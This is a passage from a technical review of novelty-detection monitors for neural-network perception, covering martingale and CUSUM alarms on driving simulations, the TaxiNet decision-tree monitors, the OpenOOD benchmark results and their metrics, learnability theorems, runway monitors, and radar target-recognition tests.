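A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1 = 5. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The game is fair because the average of f(p) over p between 0 and 1 is 1. If the frames are familiar and their p-values are independent, the gambler can't expect to make a profit.

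Three frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise the stake to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Suppose the system sounds an alarm when the stake passes 100. In a fair game, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would finish with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the system runs. A per-frame threshold has no such limit, because its false alarms keep accumulating. The same kind of test can run on data from a whole fleet.

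The drawback is that the stake shrinks while everything is normal. A familiar frame typically multiplies it by about 0.82, so after 50 familiar frames it will be near 0.00006. It would then take nine frames with p-values of 0.01, instead of three, to raise the stake above 100.

The distance version avoids this by multiplying the evidence from only the last N frames, for example the last ten. It can therefore react quickly at any time, but it loses the guarantee for the whole run. Under the same assumptions, each ten-frame window has at most a 1% chance of passing 100, but an hour of video at 20 frames a second contains about 72,000 overlapping windows.

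Cai and Koutsoukos also avoid having to choose a single betting function. The general form is ε × p^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1, and the example above uses ε = 0.5. A low ε bets heavily on very small p-values, while an ε near 1 hardly bets at all. The monitor computes the final stake for every ε and takes the average:

M = ∫₀¹ Πᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

For three p-values of 0.01, this average is about 165, compared with 125 for ε = 0.5 alone.

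### The cumulative-sum alarm

The autoencoder version gathers its evidence differently. It produces N slightly different reconstructions of the current frame, computes a p-value for each and combines them into one value of M. It then needs a way to tell a lasting change from a single odd frame, for which it uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ)

The constant δ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every frame, so that S stays near zero on familiar input. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, after which S normally returns to zero. (The published formula uses M itself, but Cai and Koutsoukos used its logarithm in their experiments because M becomes very large.)

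One of their settings was δ = 6 and τ = 156. If log M suddenly rises to 20 and stays there, S grows by 14 per frame and passes 156 on the twelfth frame, which is 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second. If log M is 20 for only one frame, S rises to 14 and the allowance brings it back to zero within about three ordinary frames.

### Why correlated frames strain the guarantee

The 1% limit assumes that the p-values are independent. Neighbouring video frames show almost the same scene, so their p-values tend to be low or high together. In one of the familiar test runs, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly kept the p-values low until the car had passed it. A drone circling a vehicle that is rare but present in the training data would have the same problem for much longer.

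Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten frames are identical and have the same p-value. With ε = 0.5, the stake passes 100 whenever that p-value is below about 0.0995. This happens for about 10% of familiar scenes, although the theoretical maximum is 1%.

The ten reconstructions in the autoencoder version are even less independent, because they all come from one frame. If each has a p-value of 0.01, the stake is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, although the monitor has seen only one frame, and about 1% of familiar frames would look as unusual. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos argued that these p-values were independent and evenly spread, but in their 2022 paper they conceded that this is not so. The monitor also depends heavily on the cumulative sum. In the 2022 paper, values of M for familiar and novel frames overlapped by about 32%, so a threshold on M alone would have caused many false alarms.

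For the distance version, the researchers argued in 2020 that frames arrive so fast that neighbouring ones differ mainly by random noise, so their order within a short window would not matter. But the p-values must also be independent, and an unusual object that stays in view makes all of them low. In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos measured the correlation between novelty scores over time and chose windows long enough for the average correlation to fall below 0.1, which took ten frames in the braking experiment. The average can be that low even when adjacent frames are strongly correlated, and the researchers acknowledge that the p-values in a window may not be independent.

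Using a fixed calibration set also makes the p-values depend on each other, though this effect is usually smaller. If the set happens to contain too few unusual images, every later p-value will be slightly too low. For all these reasons, the 1% limit does not apply to the Vanderbilt monitor, and its thresholds come from experiments.

### Delay, false alarms and execution time

The main experiment used a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, while a neural network estimated the remaining distance from camera images. The training images contained little or no rain (0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100). In conditions like those in training, the network's average error was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, it grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

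Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes, and in 92 of them the rain went beyond the training range. With each setting in the table below, the monitor caught all 92 and raised no false alarms in the other 108. The delay counts from the moment the rain left the range, and the execution times come from the 2022 paper.

| Version | N | Average delay | Median time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 reconstructions | 0.99 s | 15.5 ms |
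| Autoencoder | 10 reconstructions | 0.93 s | 31.4 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 reconstructions | 0.92 s | 64.7 ms |
| Distance | 10 frames | 0.89 s | 2.4 ms |
| Distance | 20 frames | 0.66 s | 2.3 ms |

The distance version was faster in both respects. At 95 km/h the car covers about 17 metres in 0.66 seconds and 26 metres in 0.99 seconds. But the rain increased gradually, so the distance estimates were still fairly accurate when the count began.

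All the execution times are from a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The distance-estimating network took 3.9 ms per frame, and the autoencoder version of the monitor with ten reconstructions took eight times as long. With 20 reconstructions it could not keep up with the camera, which delivered a frame every 50 ms, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe their monitors as fast enough for real-time use.

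The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers searched for thresholds that gave short delays and few false alarms, apparently on the same 200 episodes they used to report the results. The 108 familiar episodes were also short. If each lasted about seven seconds, like the one the researchers illustrate, they total less than 13 minutes of driving. Even without the tuning, zero false alarms in that time would be statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour.

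The 2022 paper also tested the monitor on real recordings from Ford vehicles. The training images came from cloudy weather on freeways and bridges, and the novel ones from sunny residential streets. Across 50 familiar and 50 novel sequences of 20 seconds each, the basic monitors raised no false alarms and missed at most one novel sequence at any setting. They took about 1.4 to 2 seconds to respond, partly because this camera recorded only seven frames a second. The novel sequences were probably easy to recognise because both the weather and the type of road differed from the training images.

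Another experiment used black lines painted on a simulated road, an attack that can steer a self-driving car off course. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but only 69 episodes ended in a crash. The monitor could not tell a harmful attack from a harmless one, because it checked only whether the images were unusual. Cai and Koutsoukos left open whether an attacker could design lines that deceive both the driving network and the monitor.

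To match alarms more closely to actual errors, the 2022 version can use saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects the network's output. The monitor gives less weight to unusual features in parts that have little effect. In the braking experiment, this increased the average delay of the autoencoder version with ten reconstructions from 18.7 to 23.4 frames. The researchers consider the later alarms more consistent with the network's errors, which were still very small when the rain first went outside the training range.

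Results on images from Boeing were weaker. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports an AUROC of about 85% on airport images in which aircraft and ground vehicles were familiar and people were the unknown class. The test judged each image separately, without accumulating evidence over time, and a person on an airfield is a subtler change than heavy rain across the whole frame. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, list an undersea vehicle among the monitor's evaluations, but the low false alarm counts they highlight come from simulators.

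### Learning a monitor for TaxiNet from simulated failures

The Berkeley team built a monitor that predicts failures without using the camera images. It protects TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for the program. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and a controller uses the estimate to steer.

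In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues built the monitor in four steps with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by running many simulations.

1. The researchers described the range of conditions to simulate, including the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading.
2. They defined success. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
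3. They ran 500 simulations and labelled every moment as safe or unsafe according to what happened shortly afterwards. The label skipped the next five time steps, to leave time for a response, and then required the aircraft to meet the standard in at least eight of the following ten.
4. They trained a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests, to predict the label from the conditions. They weighted its errors so that it would raise more false alarms and miss fewer dangerous situations.

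A tree that used only the weather, time of day and starting position raised most of its alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow often caused TaxiNet to steer off the runway. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, the tree raised far fewer alerts, even though it had no information about shadows.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks hid the centreline. The researchers trained another tree that also took account of skid marks over the last ten time steps. After ten time steps over skid marks, this tree switched control to a simple program that imitated a human pilot and brought the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again once the skid marks ended.

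An alert from this monitor means the aircraft is likely to leave the centreline, whether or not the image is unusual. Engineers can read a small decision tree and check its logic. But the tree can only respond to conditions that somebody thought to include, as the skid marks showed. A novelty detector that examines the images might have detected them without anyone listing them first. The tree also needs reliable measurements of every condition during operation. A simulator can supply the position of each skid mark, but a real aircraft would need a runway map or a trustworthy sensor.

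Simulated failures can also help engineers improve the network itself. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how an earlier round of VerifAI tests guided the retraining of TaxiNet, which raised the share of successful runs from 55% to 86%. The researchers called the remaining 14% clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the decision trees with example runs but give no detection or false alarm rates, so it is unknown how much the trees would reduce such failures.

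## How reliable detectors are on general benchmarks

The Vanderbilt and Berkeley teams each tested their monitors on their own data, so their results don't show which approach works better. A benchmark allows comparison by testing every detector on the same familiar and novel inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a large benchmark from ordinary photographs and ran about 40 methods on it in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

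### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

The benchmark covers classifiers for four sets of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The procedure for the full ImageNet has five steps.

1. Take a classifier that has learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
2. Set aside 45,000 new photographs of those classes as the familiar test set.
3. Gather photographs of other things from five public collections as the novel test sets.
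4. Tune each detector's settings on separate images, 5,000 familiar and 1,763 novel.
5. Compute the AUROC for each novel collection and average it within two groups, near and far.

The fourth step matters because researchers had often tuned detectors on the test images, which makes results look better than they are. The first version of OpenOOD had a similar flaw. Some classes appeared in both the outlier examples used for training and the supposedly novel test images, so detectors could learn to recognise those classes.

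Near novelty resembles the familiar data more closely than far novelty does. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, while the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. A military equivalent of near novelty would be a new variant of a known tank. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide novel images by content in this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the image collections by how difficult they were for detectors. This grouping therefore creates some of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet.

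The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the scores. One of these, ASH, removes many of the network's internal activations before computing an energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
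| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

No method did best on every benchmark. Of the scores in the table, ASH did best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Before Müller and Hein's correction for feature length, the Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing on near novelty for ImageNet. The best result on near novelty for ImageNet, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with a classifier whose training images included many distorted copies.

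Outlier exposure helped mainly when its sample outliers resembled the test images. On CIFAR-100, it scored 88% for near novelty, where one test collection was similar to the outliers. It scored 81% for far novelty, where several methods that don't use sample outliers did better.

All these figures come from tests in which familiar objects look much as they did in training. The test that Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum adds blurred or noisy photographs, drawings and other new versions of the known classes to the familiar images, and the detector should accept them. On this test, near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most methods. For softmax it fell from 76% to 61%, so a detector of this kind would often flag a familiar vehicle in fog as something new. But the classifier correctly labelled only 54% of the enlarged familiar set, so many of these false alarms would have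 stopped a wrong label.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find high miss rates. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors based on softmax, energy and similar scores on 14 ImageNet classifiers. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detectors missed more than 60% of novel images on average. Softmax and energy missed about 53% in Müller and Hein's comparison, which used different test images.

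Larger-scale pretraining helps. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, which was pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, beat a network of the same size trained only on ImageNet in every comparison. But a network that is better at recognising known classes is not necessarily better at rejecting unknown ones, as the aircraft experiment by Chen, Xiao and Fang showed.

### Two opposite meanings of FPR95

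FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It has two meanings because researchers disagree about which inputs to call positive.

- If familiar inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Li and colleagues use this meaning, as do *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, *In or Out?* (2023), *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).
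- If novel inputs are positive, FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of novel inputs. Zhang and colleagues adopted this meaning for OpenOOD v1.5.

According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers cite one another while switching between the two meanings without explanation. Readers cannot tell from the benchmark's name alone which meaning applies, because the *Scaling* paper uses OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet test sets with the older meaning.

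The surveillance drone's sensitive setting flags 90% of novel objects and 5% of familiar ones, so its FPR95 under the first meaning is 10%. To find its FPR95 under the second meaning, engineers would have to lower the threshold until the detector caught 95% of novel objects, then measure the false alarm rate. The result could be 6% or 30%, and they can't work it out from the figures for the sensitive setting.

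### What a high AUROC can hide

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a refined softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a single threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, ODIN caught 96% of the images in a novel collection of varied objects, 89% in one of scenes and 49% in one of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 90%, even though it missed about half of them at that threshold. House numbers are in OpenOOD's far group for CIFAR-10, so a "far" label does not guarantee easy detection.

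AUROC can mislead because it equals the detection rate averaged over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. A crew may be able to tolerate only false alarm rates below 1%, and that range contributes at most one percentage point to the AUROC.

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose familiar and novel scores follow bell curves of equal width. The detection rate D at a false alarm rate F is then

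D = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − F))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The first and last rows of the table use ASH's near and far results on ImageNet.

| AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.2% | 29% | 11% | 2% |
| 90.0% | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 95.7% | 78% | 54% | 26% |

Real score distributions differ from the model's, as ODIN's 49% shows, but the fall towards the right of the table is typical of overlapping scores. In this model, the drone's strict setting, which catches 60% of novel objects at a 1% false alarm rate, would need an AUROC of about 97%. That is slightly higher than the best far-OOD result on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, and much higher than any near-OOD result.

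Even a perfect AUROC shows only that some threshold separates the familiar test images from the novel ones. If the two sets of scores lie close together, a small change in lighting could push familiar inputs across that threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose plotting both error rates against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves, which rewards wide separation. Rescaling the scores changes this measure, so they recommend also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold. They advise choosing that threshold without using the final novel test sets and keeping it the same for all of them, as a fielded system would have to.

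### When novelty detection is learnable

A better score might improve these numbers, but some critics doubt the task itself. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a 2022 proof that no algorithm can learn to detect novelty in general. They call detection learnable if, as the number *n* of familiar training examples grows, the learned detector approaches the best one available in every situation under consideration:

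expected [risk of learned detector − lowest possible risk] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

Risk is the average loss from mistakes. If a fraction π of inputs is novel, the overall risk is (1 − π) times the risk on familiar inputs plus π times the risk on novel ones.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always learn the best detector when familiar and novel inputs can look the same. Suppose that an ordinary truck and a truck with a hidden missile launcher look identical from above, and only the ordinary truck is in the training data. The best detector accepts the image if launchers are rare and flags it if they are common. The training data contains no launchers, so an algorithm cannot learn from it how common they are and cannot choose correctly in both cases. They also prove a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on how common novel inputs are.

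Keeping the two groups apart is not enough either. Any finite training set is compatible with endless ways of drawing the border between familiar and novel, and a detector has to pick one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that this obstacle remains even if the algorithm may demand as many examples as it likes. But both teams also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

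- There is no overlap, and only finitely many different inputs are possible. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only in this case. Digital images technically qualify, but their number is so vast that this is little comfort.
- The familiar data comes from one of a finite number of distributions, and for each of them a single detector is close to the best possible both on the familiar data and on every kind of novelty that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility.
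- A gap wider than some known distance τ separates familiar inputs from novel ones.
- There is no overlap, and the probability density of either the familiar or the novel inputs varies smoothly.
- There is no overlap, the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), and they have a continuous probability distribution.

The last three conditions come from Garov and Chaudhuri. If engineers know a limit on the size of the familiar region, they can say in advance how many examples they need under the gap and smoothness conditions, but not under the convexity condition.

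The gap condition leads to a simple detector, which accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and threshold τ. It never accepts a novel input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as training examples fill the familiar region.

The theorems therefore do not rule out detectors that work on inputs very different from the training data, where a gap between the two distributions is plausible. Fang and colleagues make this point about images that differ clearly in both content and style. There may be no such gap between a tank and its next variant, and an adversary who disguises a launcher as an ordinary truck deliberately creates the overlap that makes detection unlearnable.

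### Novelty is a poor stand-in for error

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object to novelty detection as a goal. A model can be right on novel inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so even a perfect novelty detector would discard some correct answers and let some errors through.

It is hard even to decide which inputs are novel. A CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. As researchers brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images became novel. If a benchmark counted images from the first step as novel and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary ones, a detector that flagged every novel image and no others would catch 76% of the classifier's errors. But about four out of five of the images it flagged would be ones the classifier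 got right.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 scenarios, which combined two network designs with unfamiliar classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. They concluded that very good results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by how well they detect novelty does not identify the one that best catches errors. They also found that monitors improve when engineers leave out the training examples that the model gets wrong.

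Their objection is weaker for unfamiliar classes, because correctly flagging a novel input also catches an error. Grading monitors by the errors they catch measures what the operator cares about, but the choice of test images remains a problem. A monitor that catches most errors in summer imagery may still miss those in snow.

### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues argue that common scores don't measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input came from a different distribution from the training data. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training. A softmax or energy score measures how unsure the network is about which known label fits.

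In one experiment, a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 54% for detecting the dogs.

To estimate how much of the problem comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and novel features, an advantage no real detector has. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult novel set. With the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, but their oracle is limited to a straight boundary, so a more flexible one might do better.

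Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Keeping only the most informative feature directions, selected using knowledge of the novel images, raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse.

Detectors that rely on a network's uncertainty fail for a different reason. A network can also be unsure how to label a familiar photograph if it contains several objects. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from novel ones, AUROC was only about 60%. A drone's detector might have the same problem with a column of mixed vehicles.

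Several popular remedies have related limits:

- Ensembles disagree less as the amount of familiar training data grows, although novel inputs are no less likely to appear.
- Outlier exposure improved most of the tests with unfamiliar classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.
- An extra "other" class worked only for novelty like its own examples. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

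Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input would be among novel inputs as well as familiar ones, so these methods have to assume something about what novel inputs look like. The learnability theorems lead to the same requirement. Military developers therefore have a reason to build detectors around expected changes, such as new terrain or modified vehicles, and to expect them to be less reliable on other changes.

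### Combining rough monitors on runway images

A defender of novelty detection can accept much of this criticism and still argue that a rough proxy reduces risk when other monitors catch what it misses. In 2026, Dario and colleagues tested such a combination on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The images came from LARD, a public dataset of runway views. The researchers set limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, and 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images, made with Google Earth Studio, met those limits. The researchers used these 7,868 images, which showed 27 runways, to train and validate a small object detector, YOLOv5-n. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images outside the limits. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box. A box counted as correct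 only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

Three monitors worked in sequence:

- The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside its operational design domain, which included a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 10 degrees of roll. It used position and attitude data, not the image.
- The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
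- The model monitor examined the network's logits for each detected runway. It had grouped the logits from correct training detections and drawn a box around each group, and it rejected a detection that fell outside all the boxes.

Dario and colleagues scored the monitors with three safety metrics, each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share where the monitor rejected a wrong result from the network, residual hazard is the share where it accepted a wrong result, and availability cost is the share where it rejected a correct one. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the error rate among accepted images. All values are percentages.

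| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Domain + input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Domain + model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Input + model | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

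Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together removed about half of the errors (48%), and that their individual gains nearly add up. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted results fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The input monitor, the only one of the three that is a novelty detector in Dario and colleagues' strict sense, contributed almost nothing to that improvement. The domain monitor's rejections of correct results are easier to defend, because an aircraft outside its stated limits should not rely on the network even when the network is right.

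A second experiment compared the input and model monitors on test images with added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three levels. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The input monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, which is the right response when the camera is nearly useless. The model monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%.

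The input monitor was less helpful under milder changes. In medium fog, the network was still right on 74% of images, but the monitor rejected 79% of all images. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate rose to 38.6%, yet the monitor rejected about as many images as it had in clear conditions and missed most of the errors.

Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. Heavy rejection is harder to accept on a military drone, which may have to fly in fog or snow for weeks. They also conclude that their monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Their input monitor was deliberately simple, so a detector with richer features might do better. In their tests, the input monitor was most useful for recognising conditions so bad that the network should not run, and it did little to separate right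 answers from wrong ones in ordinary images.

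## What tests on military radar and aerial images show

The benchmarks above use ordinary photographs, but many military recognisers work on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A SAR sensor on an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image like one from a much longer antenna. These images are harder to interpret than photographs. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, point to grainy noise called speckle, reflections from the surroundings, and the similar echoes that different vehicles return, all of which can hide the difference between a known vehicle and an unknown one.

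### MSTAR and SAMPLE

Most public research on recognising vehicles in radar images relies on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military collection from the 1990s. The version most researchers use covers ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a classifier learns from images in which the radar looks down at 17 degrees, then recognises the same types at 15 degrees. A harder test uses images taken at 30 degrees, where the vehicles' shadows are shorter and their echoes look different. Modern networks score almost perfectly on the standard test. However, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger dataset, warns that such results do not show that the recognition problem is solved, because MSTAR's images were collected under ideal conditions.

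Real radar images of military vehicles are expensive to collect, so developers often train classifiers on simulated ones. SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulations of the same vehicles in the same positions. The two versions differ slightly, a problem that DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls the "synthetic/measurement gap". The pairs let researchers test whether this gap triggers a novelty detector and whether it affects the classifier.

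### The Navy and Air Force study

Rainey and colleagues used SAMPLE to test whether novelty flags show when a classifier is likely to fail. They trained 50 small ResNets, identical except for their random starting weights, on 806 simulated images. During training, they added fresh random noise to every image, with a standard deviation of 1.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. This distorts the images badly, but it presumably makes a network rely less on the background and on single pixels. Training with the noise raised accuracy on a set of measured images from 11–26% to 73–92%.

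For each network, a nearest-neighbour detector compared new images with the noisy simulated ones, using a threshold that should flag about 1% of familiar images. The researchers reported detailed results for four networks, chosen to range from the least accurate on measured images (A) to the most accurate (D). The table gives the results for k = 1, in percent.

| Images | Network | Flagged | Accuracy, unflagged | Accuracy, flagged |
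|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | A | 66 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| | B | 92 | 83.2 | 91.7 |
| | C | 48 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| | D | 91 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Measured, similar angle | A | 30 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| | B | 30 | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| | C | 16 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| | D | 32 | 91.7 | 77.8 |
| Measured, about 30 degrees | A | 88 | 35.7 | 25.0 |
| | B | 89 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| | C | 82 | 71.4 | 38.7 |
| | D | 96 | 100.0 | 79.8 |

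The detector also flagged every one of 7,200 photographs of household objects and 7,200 images of pure noise.

The clean simulated images show most clearly that an image can be novel to a network without being misclassified. The detector flagged about half to nine-tenths of them, yet the networks classified more than 90% of the flagged images correctly. The flags were accurate in the narrow sense that the networks had trained only on noisy images. But 806 of the 1,345 clean images were the originals of the training images. Network B's detector flagged 1,238 clean images, so it must have flagged at least 699 of those originals.

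Measured images were flagged less often than clean simulated ones, even though the networks made more mistakes on them. Anyone using the flag rate to judge where the classifier was safe to use would have ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

Among the measured images taken at a similar angle, the networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. If network D had abstained on every flagged image, it would have withheld 96 of its 172 errors along with 336 correct answers, and its accuracy would have risen from 87% on all the images to 92% on the remaining ones. Network C would have withheld only 59 of its 254 errors.

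At the steeper angle, the detector flagged almost every image, whether or not the network classified it correctly. Network D had the highest flag rate and the highest overall accuracy, 81%. Network A had a similar flag rate but classified only 26% of the images correctly. Across all 50 networks, accuracy at this angle ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, although all were trained on the same images. If a detector reports only that an image is unlike the training data, a commander cannot use it to determine whether the network on board is one of the accurate ones.

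The researchers also checked whether networks with fewer flagged images tended to be more accurate. They found a statistically significant correlation only for measured images at the similar angle, and it was weak (0.36 for k = 1). At the steeper angle, the correlation was practically zero (0.02).

From these results, Rainey and colleagues concluded that their detector was not a good proxy for performance. They distinguish "in-distribution" data, which resembles the training data, from "in-task" data, on which the model can still do its job. For a network that generalises well, plenty of data is in-task but out-of-distribution, and a novelty detector will flag it anyway. Whether a given drop in accuracy puts data out of task depends on what the user needs.

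That conclusion is sound for this detector, but the study published results for only one detection method, although the researchers mention similar results with another. All the networks use the same small design. The steep-angle set has 114 images of two vehicle types, and network D's 100% accuracy on unflagged images is based on only five of them. The researchers also chose the noise level using some of the measured images they later tested on, so the accuracy on those images is probably somewhat inflated.

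The study's most important limitation for military use is that none of its radar images showed an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. The only unfamiliar objects were in photographs, which any radar operator would recognise as the wrong kind of image. The study therefore shows that flags are a poor guide to error under covariate shift, but not how well a system would detect a new missile launcher. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the remaining public MSTAR images to SAMPLE in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, partly so that researchers could test classifiers on vehicles absent from their training library.

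### Unfamiliar vehicles in radar images

*Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard training does not teach a radar classifier how to handle new types of target. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) tests a two-stage method and measures how much outlier exposure helps when only a few labelled images are available.

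1. A network learns general radar features from about 100,000 unlabelled images, 90% of which show ships and none of which show MSTAR vehicles.
2. A small classifier learns seven MSTAR types from a few labelled images of each. The unlabelled images serve as the sample outliers.

The novelty score is a version of the maximum softmax probability. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 250 runs with 25 labelled images per type.

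| Novel inputs | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three MSTAR types left out of training | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on three backgrounds | 52.5–68.3 | 87.2–97.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |

Without outlier exposure, the classifier was usually more confident about noise and digits than about real vehicles, so its AUROC was far worse than guessing. Outlier exposure almost eliminated this problem, but it barely improved detection of the vehicles left out of training, which are the closest match to a new type on a battlefield. In the bell-curve model used earlier for the benchmark results, an AUROC of 84% means detecting about 18% of novel vehicles at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with the 60% assumed in the running example's strict setting.

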